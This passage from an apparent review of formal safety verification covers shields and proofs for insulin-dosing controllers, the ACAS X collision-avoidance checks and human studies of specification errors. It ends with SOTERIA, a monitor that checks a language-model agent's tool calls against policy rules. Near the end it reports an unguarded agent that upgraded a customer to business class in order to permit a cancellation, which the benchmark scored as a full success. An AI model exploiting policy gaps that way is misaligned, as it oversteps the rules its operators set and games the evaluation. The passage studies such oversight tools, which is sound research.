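Kwon and colleagues trained policies with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which REVEL was compared with, and seven other algorithms that also try to limit an expected total penalty. They trained each policy on simulated days from one patient, then tested it for a simulated week on nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type. The risk index in the table combines low and high readings, giving more weight to low ones, and a lower index is better.

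| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
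| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The safety targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on new patients. PCPO never learned to control glucose. Performance on the new patients fell seriously, but the seven still averaged more than the 70% of time in range that the American Diabetes Association recommends. Training on one patient is a severe test, and the results do not show how policies trained on many patients would perform.

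### Fewer lows, more highs

Kwon and colleagues then added two shields to the finished policies. One follows fixed rules modelled on those of commercial pumps:

- Below 70 mg/dL, give 15 grams of carbohydrate and no extra insulin.
- Below 100 and falling, give no extra insulin.
- Above 250, give extra insulin if fewer than two units are still active.

The other shield uses a neural network, adjusted to each patient's recent data, to predict glucose over the next two hours. It makes a forecast for each of the doses the policy is most likely to choose, paired with every possible meal size. The shield makes the policy less likely to choose a combination if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold. If glucose is already below 60, it pushes the policy towards carbohydrate and away from insulin.

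These are the results for two of the algorithms in type 1 diabetes:

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.73% | 12.43% | 0.34% | 4.82 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.73% | 1.83% | 7.11% | 6.00 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.92% | 5.52% | 0.17% | 3.23 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.72% | 13.33% | 1.99% | 5.49 |
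| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.15% | 3.47% | 14.17% | 9.35 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.81% | 4.04% | 2.39% | 3.90 |

For all eight algorithms, the fixed rules reduced low-glucose events but increased high-glucose events and the risk index. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increases to a cycle in which a large correction pushes glucose too low, the rescue meal pushes it too high, and another correction follows. Each rule is reasonable for the reading that triggers it, but none takes into account the sequence that causes the harm.

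The predictive shield raised time in range by an average of 4.6 percentage points across the eight algorithms and lowered the risk index for all of them. The paper reports that it also reduced high-glucose events for every algorithm, but its tables show slight increases for four, including PPO-Lag. The fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events than the predictive shield for every algorithm. Which shield is safer therefore depends on how much weight low readings get relative to high ones. The predictive shield does better on the risk index, but the fixed rules would do better under a specification that only forbids low glucose.

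The gains were larger in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the predictive shield raised CPO's time in range from 82% to 95% and PPO-Lag's from 80% to 94%. Without a pump, the shield improved average time in range for every algorithm, but for some it also made glucose swing more widely. The shield still helped when simulated patients ignored half of the recommendations, although Kwon and colleagues chose the best penalty setting from the same results, which biases the result in the shield's favor.

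A predictive shield cannot make a poor policy perform well, because it only adjusts the policy's choices. With the shield, PCPO's time in range in type 1 diabetes rose only from 34.6% to 34.9%.

### Why the predictive shield gives no proof

Kwon and colleagues do prove a theorem about their shield. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, then

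P(glucose stays at or above 70 during the forecast) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the true level is at most ε below the network's forecast. Because the forecast is at least ε above the limit, the true level cannot then be below the limit. With a threshold of 80 mg/dL, ε is 10 mg/dL, but nobody has established how often the network's error stays within that margin.

Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the network's typical error in one of their tests. On an unseen test set, however, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. These averages don't give a value for α because they include underestimates, which are harmless here. But the average error for children with type 1 is three times the margin, so there is little reason to expect α to be small for them.

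The shield as implemented also differs from the one in the theorem. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an unsafe action's probability and then rescales, so the policy can still choose the action. A penalty of 5 makes the action about 150 times less likely relative to an unpenalized one. Doses outside the policy's top few choices get no forecast.

The shield also pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80. Small forecast errors near the clinical limit of 70 had triggered repeated, unnecessary rescue meals, so Kwon and colleagues leave this range to the original policy. The pause makes control smoother, but it removes the predictive check as glucose approaches and crosses the limit. The forecasts also cover only two hours, while insulin can act for six.

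### A proof about glucose itself

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger result in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, that their controller keeps glucose in the safe range indefinitely under stated conditions. They designed the controller by hand, so it contains no learned policy. A controller with such a proof could in principle serve as the verified backup in a shield.

The proof uses a standard model with three quantities. G is the amount by which glucose exceeds the patient's usual level G_b, X is the strength of insulin's effect on glucose, and I is the amount by which insulin in the blood exceeds its usual level I_b. Their rates of change are

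G′ = −S × G − X × (G + G_b) + D

X′ = −P₂ × X + P₃ × I

I′ = −n × (I + I_b) + u/V

where u is the pump rate, D is the rate at which meals add glucose, and V is the volume in which the insulin spreads. S, P₂, P₃ and n differ between patients. S measures how strongly the body returns glucose to its usual level without extra insulin.

The controller works backwards through this chain. It uses the glucose level to set a target for insulin's effect, up to a maximum κ. The gap between that target and the estimated effect determines how much insulin the blood should contain, and the gap in blood insulin determines the pump rate. In the tests the usual level was 80, and the controller set the target effect to zero at or below 125 mg/dL, the middle of the range.

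The theorem states that glucose never leaves the range and the pump never exceeds its limit, provided that:

- the system starts inside its permitted limits;
- the patient's parameters lie within known ranges;
- meals never add glucose faster than a known limit D_max;
- errors in the estimates of G, X and I stay within known limits;
- six inequalities, called feasibility conditions, hold.

Two of the inequalities concern the edges of the glucose range. Let r be the largest possible difference between the insulin effect the controller asks for and the effect it gets. For a usual level of 80, they become

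180 × (κ − r) > D_max

10 × S > 70 × r

At 180 mg/dL, insulin must be able to remove glucose faster than the largest meal can add it. At 70, the body's tendency to return to 80 must outweigh any remaining insulin effect. With the average S of 0.028 per minute, r must be below 0.004. If a meal can add 2 mg/dL per minute and r is close to that limit, κ must be greater than about 0.015. The controller then has to keep insulin's effect within roughly a quarter of its maximum.

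The other four conditions require insulin's effect and its level in the blood to rise and fall fast enough to follow their targets. The pump can speed up a rise, but a fall depends on how quickly the body clears insulin. If clearance is too slow, the proof fails at any pump rate.

Singh and colleagues do not give values for κ, D_max or the error limits, so readers cannot check whether the conditions held in their tests. The proof assumes the error limits are absolute, but they are only three standard deviations, as calculated by a statistical filter. The theorem also does not cover exercise that removes glucose, because the term D can only add it.

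In simulations of the three-quantity model, the controller always kept glucose in range. The tests included a patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the model assumed, and 300 three-day runs with varied meals, varied patients or both. One standard controller without such a proof also kept glucose in range for both patients in the direct comparison, but it needed far more computation.

The more informative test used a simulator with 13 state variables that models insulin's slow absorption from under the skin into the blood. The three-quantity model leaves out this delay and the delay in sensor readings. With three meals a day, all six virtual patients went above 180, for between 1.25% and 10.42% of the time. Three of the six also went above 180 briefly without eating. None went below 70, which is the more urgent danger, and time in range averaged 93.4% with meals. These are good clinical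 figures, but the theorem ruled out any reading above 180, so the guarantee did not hold in the more realistic model. Singh and colleagues leave a proof for that model to future work.

### Verified code around a neural network

Venugopalan and colleagues came closest to treating a real person with a learned model constrained by verified software. Their system, GlucOS, lets a neural network propose insulin doses. The network learned from data to anticipate meals but did not use reinforcement learning. A simple controller calculates its own dose from current glucose readings and the insulin still active in the body.

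Over a long enough period, any correct dosing method has to deliver about the same total amount of insulin. GlucOS therefore limits how far the network's total over the past three hours can depart from the simple controller's. The network can exceed the controller's total by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without eating (three units for someone who needs one unit an hour). If the expected meal never comes, the body's continued glucose production should offset the extra insulin over the next three hours.

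Venugopalan and colleagues tested this limit against an extreme fault by multiplying the network's doses by ten for 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, glucose was too low all the time, which would probably have killed a real patient, but with it, glucose was in range 78% of the time. When the network was working properly, the limit lowered average time in range slightly, from 88.4% to 86.8%, compared with 82.5% for the simple controller alone.

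GlucOS also checks whether glucose responds as predicted, much as justified speculative control checks a vehicle's motion. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the system stops delivering insulin. If this continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user and hands over control. During 90 days of use by one person, glucose fell this much faster than predicted 9% of the time, and the longest episode lasted 65 minutes. A review of one week traced all five of that week's longer episodes to exercise.

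The formal proofs cover the code that calculates and limits doses. Venugopalan and colleagues translated key functions by hand from Swift, the app's language, into Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. They found nine bugs in less prominent parts of the code, such as user settings, that affected the core algorithms in subtle ways. The core algorithms themselves were all correct. Unit tests, not a proof, support the claim that the Dafny and Swift versions match. The proofs also depend on the sensor maker's stated error limits, and they do not establish that a patient's glucose will stay in range.

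Only one person used the complete system. In the one week reported with the neural network, glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3% with the simple controller, and time below 70 fell from 0.67% to zero. The system used the simple controller's command 27% of the time. One week of data from one person is too little to show how often rare failures occur. Six other people used only the app's warnings of low glucose, and their average time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months.

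### Evidence from patients

Most learned insulin policies have not reached patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (Panagiotou, Strømmen and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 studies of reinforcement learning for insulin. Its table gives a clinical evaluation for only two, and both retrospectively compared the system's suggestions with clinicians'.

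*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial of a learned policy in 16 patients. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the policy. The paper's abstract does not mention formal verification.

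Other projects discourage risky doses during training or correct doses afterwards. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* subtracts 0.001 × dose² from the reward for each dose. The penalty for a dose of 20 units is 0.4, twice the largest reward available for good glucose control, which discourages large doses without ruling them out. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* combines a similar incentive with a separate module that adjusts the dose according to current glucose and its trend.

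Some safeguards are given more formal names than they justify. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes "formal safety verification" for a language model that recommends insulin doses. The safeguard reduces any dose that would take active insulin above a fixed cap, and blocks extra insulin when glucose is low and falling quickly. These rules limit the dose whatever the model recommends, but a guarantee about glucose also requires a proof, based on a model of the patient, that connects the dose limit to glucose levels.

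There appears to be no published clinical trial of a learned controller with a formal safety proof for dosing insulin or any other drug. Sirman and colleagues verified a network for antibiotic dosing, so such a proof is possible for a simpler dosing problem. For anaesthesia, the clinical evidence comes from systems with no reported proof. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a study in which reinforcement learning controlled the anaesthetic propofol in healthy volunteers more accurately and steadily than a conventional method. It also describes a randomized trial of 242 patients in which an automated system kept the depth of anaesthesia near its target for longer than manual control did.

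Commercial insulin systems use more conventional methods, and Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none used deep neural networks. They cite as a benchmark for their own results a six-month, multicentre randomized trial of automated insulin delivery, in which time with low glucose fell by 0.9 percentage points. Like Waymo's crash record, such a trial covers everything that happens in use, including sensor errors, exercise and forgotten meals, but it may miss rare failures.

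Formal methods have been used in this field for some time, and *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) cites earlier work on checking an artificial pancreas while it runs. It is less clear what a proof would contribute to an application for approval. Panagiotou and colleagues say that learned dosing systems must comply with FDA guidelines and with the European Union's rules on AI and medical devices, and that regulation has to adapt to systems that keep learning. A policy that changes after its trial differs somewhat from the one tested. GlucOS suggests one way to handle this, since users can replace its neural network without changing the verified limit on insulin.

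## How did failures get past a correct proof?

Singh and colleagues correctly proved that glucose would not exceed a certain level in their three-quantity model. When a more realistic simulator replaced that model, all six virtual patients exceeded it. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so when a system with a correct proof fails, the fault must lie elsewhere in the guarantee. It may be in the property, the horizon, the starting states, the environment model or the sensor readings. Somebody may also have mistaken a rule about single steps for a rule about whole runs, or the running software may differ from what the proof describes.

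### Sorting the failures

Verification also exposes many errors. For example, a Pong controller could let the paddle miss a ball near the edge of the screen. The specification was correct, so the proof attempt failed and revealed the fault. In the cases below, the original specification, proof or calculation did not reveal the fault.

| What was wrong | Case | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The property | A published drone controller had no requirement to land when the battery became critical, and a recreation of it did not always land | A later check that included the requirement |
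| The horizon | Cart-pole trees that were safe for ten steps failed before step 200 | A longer horizon and simulated runs |
| The environment model | Glucose rose above a proved limit of 180 mg/dL | A simulator in which insulin absorbs slowly |
| A local rule taken for a global one | A shield that applied a 5% limit at each step allowed a total risk of 48% | A calculation of the risk over whole runs |
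| The running code | An insulin shield made unsafe doses less likely, while its theorem assumes that it forbids them | A comparison of the theorem with the implementation |

A wrong parameter has the same effect as a wrong model, as when the car ahead brakes harder than a following-distance proof assumes.

The table has no row for sensor-related failures because a well-documented case is hard to find. The more realistic glucose simulator also delays the sensor's readings, which may have caused part of that failure. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes suggest what a sensor-related failure could look like, although nobody had published a proof about them.

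Sometimes it isn't clear which part was wrong, as with the collisions that the RAIL shield for robot arms let through.

The usual verification tools found the problems with the drone, the cart-pole trees and the 5% shield as soon as someone used them to answer a broader question.

### ACAS X and its table of advice

One of the most detailed records of applying a proof to an industrial system comes from aviation. Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

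The core of ACAS X is much like a learned policy, although the system did not learn by trial and error. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The designers then computed a score for every piece of advice in each of about 648 billion situations. In flight, the system interpolates between these situations and picks the advice with the best score. It can issue 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or report that no action is necessary.

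Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table while the system was still in development. The table was too large to verify directly, so they worked in three stages:

1. For each advisory, find the situations in which following it is certain to prevent a near collision. They call these the safe region.
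2. Prove with a theorem prover that the region really is safe.
3. Compare the regions with the advice in the table.

The safe regions come from the aircraft's motion and do not depend on the Markov decision process, so a mistake in that model could not affect the check.

### How the safe regions were derived

Suppose an aircraft has a vertical speed v when the pilot receives the advice to climb at a rate of at least u. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate of at least a, which is usually a quarter of gravity. The slowest climb that still follows the advice gives this height H after t seconds:

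H(t) = vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches the speed u

H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

The pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so the aircraft is always at or above H(t). An intruder in level flight is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is either far enough away horizontally or far enough below that path:

for every t ≥ 0, |r − ct| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100

Here r is the horizontal distance in feet, c is the closing speed, and h is the intruder's height relative to the aircraft's starting height.

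Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 1,000 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once to the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advice is certain to work if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away, because the aircraft will have climbed 100 feet before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet. If the intruder is 5,000 feet away, the situation is outside the advice's safe region.

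A slow pilot makes the region smaller. The model allows a delay before the pilot complies, during which the aircraft may accelerate up or down by a set amount.

The theorem guarantees that no near collision ever occurs, however many advisories are issued, if the aircraft starts in the safe region for its advisory and every later advisory passes the same test.

The condition above works well in a proof, but it refers to every future moment, so it is awkward to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the boundary of each region by hand as a set of inequalities and proved that these agree with the original condition. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work and describes a way to derive such inequalities automatically.

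### The advice that conflicted with the proof

Jeannin and colleagues counted a stored situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test but another would have passed. Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of situations, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% include unsafe situations in which no advisory passes, such as two aircraft already too close to avoid each other.

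In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which was descending at the same rate. The two were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both had carried on, they would have reached the same height after 12 seconds, while still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot had followed that advice, the aircraft would have levelled off in the intruder's path and come within 67 feet of it vertically about 20 seconds later.

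The main cause was a poor estimate in the table of how long the aircraft had before they met horizontally, so the developers began to improve that part of the system.

In other counterexamples, ACAS X gave no advice when it should have. In one, two aircraft were about seven seconds apart. If the system waited one second before telling the pilot to descend, and the pilot took another three seconds to react, the descent came too late.

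Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were not faults, however, because the specification was too strict. In the model, the pilot follows each advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. When the researchers turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, it resolved many of them with later advice.

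Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about a weaker requirement in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). An advisory passes if a stronger or opposite one, issued a few seconds later, could still prevent a near collision. They rechecked all the stored situations, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft may accelerate.

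One of these counterexamples began with both aircraft descending, the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X advised the pilot to keep descending. After that, even its strongest advice, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, could not have kept the aircraft clear of the intruder. Advice to climb at the start would have worked. Not every remaining counterexample is dangerous, because passing the test is enough to establish safety, but an advisory can fail it and still be safe.

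The ACAS X team had independently found a "do not climb" problem of this kind by simulation, so finding it did not require a proof. The safe regions had the advantage that they could be compared with every stored situation and with later versions of the table.

A specification that is too lax is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further. An overly strict specification produces counterexamples that people can examine, so the mistake is fairly easy to notice.

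### What the comparison left out

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the ACAS X tables, not a verification of the system. It assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly. It covers only the situations stored in the tables, but the real system interpolates between them and can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring stored point. The comparison also omits the in-flight corrections ACAS X makes for nearby ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft.

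The proof also assumes that both aircraft fly straight in the horizontal plane and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game, much like the one used to compute an absolute shield. The intruder may manoeuvre within set limits, and the paper proves conditions under which the pilot always has a response that prevents a collision. Some limit is necessary because no aircraft can be sure of escaping a more agile one.

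Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One option was to test the final advisory and replace it if it failed the check, which would make the safe regions a shield.

### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

If a specification is too lax, someone has to notice by reading it or thinking about what it permits. Researchers often argue that people can do this because formal specifications are easy to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that make this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people.

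Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each question showed a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. It was written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Participants had to choose one of three answers:

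- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose.

After a short introduction with practice questions, each participant judged 30 specifications. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

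Participants judged most valid specifications correctly, but they usually misjudged the ones that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For safety, this mistake is worse than rejecting a valid specification, because people end up approving specifications that permit the harm.

Presenting the specification in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred English. A decision tree that is easy for a solver to verify may therefore not be easy for a person to judge. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, those more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher.

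The task was new to all the participants and the payment was small, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often professional engineers would be right. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that most real robots would need more complicated ones.

Writing a specification seems harder than reading one. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into linear temporal logic, the notation with G, F and U described earlier, and to translate formulas into English. All the researchers had encountered this logic before, and most worked in formal methods. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

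| Participants | Writing a formula | Reading a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". The sentence "whenever x is true, y must be true from then on" should be written as G(x → G y), where G means "always". Without the inner G, the formula requires y only at the moments when x is true.

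Many participants also misread "p U q", which requires that p hold until q happens and that q eventually happen. Under this standard meaning, the ship rule quoted earlier, G(keep → (no turning U not keep)), would also require every duty to keep course to end at some point, a requirement that is not in the English version.

These error rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier survey of 90 students. People who use the logic regularly would also have tools to check their formulas.

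Engineers in industry report similar difficulties. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who found it hard to understand formal notation and to spot inconsistent specifications. Most still thought formal verification could make their systems safer.

In a second study, 13 Bosch engineers with some knowledge of formal methods compared a verifier's raw counterexample with an explained version that highlighted the faulty requirement and the components involved. Most said the explanation helped them understand the problem better and faster. The study had no control group and relied largely on the engineers' own opinions. A verifier produces a counterexample only when a check fails, so explaining counterexamples does not help with a specification that is too lax.

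### True theorems about wrong specifications

An audit of program specifications showed how an error can remain despite a proof. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn programming exercises into specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each specification states which inputs are allowed and defines a correct answer in two ways, one written for clarity and one that a computer can run on test cases. A theorem establishes that both definitions accept the same answers for every allowed input.

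One of the researchers compared 300 of these exercises with their original descriptions, without help from a model. All 300 had already passed test cases and checks by other language models. The researcher found errors in 21 exercises, and an attempt to prove a program correct exposed one more, bringing the total to 22 (7.3%). Some errors were in the programs and some were in the specifications.

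The researchers also sorted the specification errors by what had found them:

| Found by | Specification errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both review and an attempted proof | 3 |
| An attempted proof only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the review found, a proof had already shown that the two versions of the specification agreed. The theorem was true, but both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise. The theorem was about the specifications and not the program, so these are not cases where a program was proved correct and then turned out to be wrong.

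The specification looked right to the human reviewer, but it contained an error caused by the way Lean groups symbols. The intended meaning was "for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is true". Lean instead grouped the condition "i is below n" with A alone. No answer could satisfy the resulting specification, and the attempted proof failed.

Specification errors were more common in easy exercises (9.7%, seven cases) than in hard ones (5.5%, four cases). With so few cases, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign in these results that simple tasks are safe from such errors.

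### What each remedy can catch

The cheapest remedy is to check automatically whether a specification is trivially true. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from a survey of people who knew temporal logic. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote the equivalent of:

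at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, then it stays above 100 for 20 seconds

Every possible vehicle satisfies this statement. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the statement counts as true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the statement is also true. Replacing "if … then" with "and" fixes the mistake.

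Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool finds formulas like this one, as well as formulas that nothing can satisfy and parts of a formula that make no difference. It can also check recorded runs for requirements that passed only because the situation they cover never arose, as "every request gets an answer" does in a run without requests. But a sensible-looking requirement can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong one, as "the pole stays up for ten steps" would.

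Simulation can reveal that an environment model is wrong if the simulator includes something the proof left out, such as the slow absorption of insulin. It can also show that a specification is too strict, as it did for ACAS X. It is less likely to catch rare events, such as the rarest cart-pole failures.

Independent review found most of the specification errors in the *AUXSPEC* audit. In a further review, two people examined 100 specifications that automatic checks had accepted and confirmed errors in ten. All ten faulty specifications permitted inputs that the exercise had ruled out, such as numbers outside the stated range. Random tests rarely reach such inputs. The two reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that both examined.

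The reviewers did far better than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. They were experts and had written descriptions to compare with. They also had to give a concrete input demonstrating each error, which may have kept them from just approving what they read. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these factors mattered most. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs alongside the specification.

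Monitors can test the assumptions of a proof while the system is running. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a method called ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. Like the software on Bohrer and colleagues' wheeled robot, it checks both the controller's commands and the behaviour of the world. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains how the check on the world works:

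1. Take the previous sensor readings as a starting state.
2. Ask whether the model permits any motion from there to the current readings.
3. If it does not, start a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second and, in its model, the brakes slow it by one metre per second every second. After one second of braking, its speed should be 19 metres per second. If the sensor reads 19.6, the monitor reports a mismatch with the model. This exposes a wrong parameter that the proof could not have revealed, but the monitor's fail-safe action still relies on the same weak brakes.

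Whether a system can recover depends on the kind of problem the monitor detects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that software can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors. A mismatch between the model and the world, however, has already had physical effects by the time the monitor detects it.

A monitor of this kind can also miss a steady sensor error. If the train's position sensor is always wrong by ten metres, successive readings still fit the model, and the train may stop ten metres too late. The monitor also cannot detect a harm that the specification omits. For example, a car may drive into a closed lane while moving exactly as its model predicts.

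### Does writing a specification down make its errors findable?

Defenders of formal methods can reply that a written specification at least gives people something to check. A controller trained only on a reward also depends on assumptions, but perhaps nobody has listed them.

The evidence supports this reply when the error is in a stated number or assumption. Bastani and colleagues stated the ten-step horizon, so König and colleagues could test a longer one. Jeannin and colleagues listed straight flight among their assumptions in 2015, and Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed that assumption six years later. The reviewers of the programming exercises could settle an argument about a specification by producing an input it handled wrongly.

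Much less evidence suggests that people will find errors just by reading. Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a research talk on temporal logic for robots. The speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of it, noticed. In the capture-the-flag experiment, translating the formulas into English did not help participants find the errors.

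Errors in a specification are hardest to catch when it omits a harm, because there is no faulty line for a reviewer to find. In a programming exercise, a reviewer can find a missing requirement by comparing the specification with the exercise. But nobody has a complete description of what people need from a driverless car, so a missing rule about closed lanes may go unnoticed until somebody thinks of it or a car drives into a closed lane.

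## Can the approach cover open-ended agents?

Unlike a driverless car, a language-model agent might do many kinds of work, such as changing a customer's flight or repairing a company's software, and nobody has modelled all the settings it could meet. It acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software that, for example, look up a reservation or send a payment. Each call names a function and supplies its inputs, so a shield can inspect the call before it runs.

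### A refund that must match a reservation

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a shield of this kind, with examples from airline customer service. One written policy is that an agent must calculate a refund from an existing reservation. As a formal rule, this becomes:

∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : Lookup. (c′.result ⇝ c.amount) ∧ (c′.reservation = c.reservation)

In words, every refund call c must have a lookup call c′ for the same reservation, and the refund amount must depend on what the lookup returned. The arrow ⇝ stands for this dependence.

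Suppose a customer asks for a refund on reservation RES123 and mentions having paid $400. The check then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $400 for RES123, using the figure from the customer's message.
2. The monitor adds the proposed call to a copy of the record of earlier calls and tests the rule.
3. The record contains no lookup of RES123, so the monitor blocks the refund and returns the reason to the agent.
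4. The agent looks up RES123, finds a fare of $320 and proposes a refund of $320.
5. The rule now holds, and the refund goes through.

He and colleagues trace these steps in full for a cancellation, and their monitor handles a refund in the same way.

The monitor guarantees that no recorded sequence of calls breaks the rule. The record starts empty, and an empty record contains no improper refund. The monitor permits a call only if the record would still satisfy the rule with that call added. The records that satisfy the rule therefore form an inductive invariant, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. Rules about a tool's result are an exception, because the monitor can finish checking them only after the tool has run.

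This proof needs almost no environment model because it covers only the calls, which the monitor observes in full. It doesn't depend on the size of the language model either. The approach can therefore extend to agents that nobody could verify directly, but the proof doesn't cover what happens to the customer.

An agent that never issues a refund satisfies the rule, so the proof does not show that the agent did its job. The proof does not show that the data were correct either, since the database may hold the wrong fare. The rule may also be too weak. It requires the refund amount to depend on the lookup but not to equal the fare, so a refund of ten times the fare would pass. A second refund for the same reservation would also pass.

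One of the recorded runs contains a real gap of this sort. The airline's policy allows passengers to cancel business-class reservations. An unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the reservation, and the benchmark gave the agent full marks. He et al. count the upgrade as an improper workaround, but their formal rule on eligibility accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class, so on its own it would accept the upgraded one.

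### Checking the plan before the first call

A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. Soteria therefore also requires the agent to write a plan and prove it correct before it calls any tool. The plan is a short program that lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch. Dafny, the verifier that GlucOS used for its dosing code, checks that:

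- every call meets the stated requirements of its tool;
- the plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end point;
- every path through the plan satisfies the rules.

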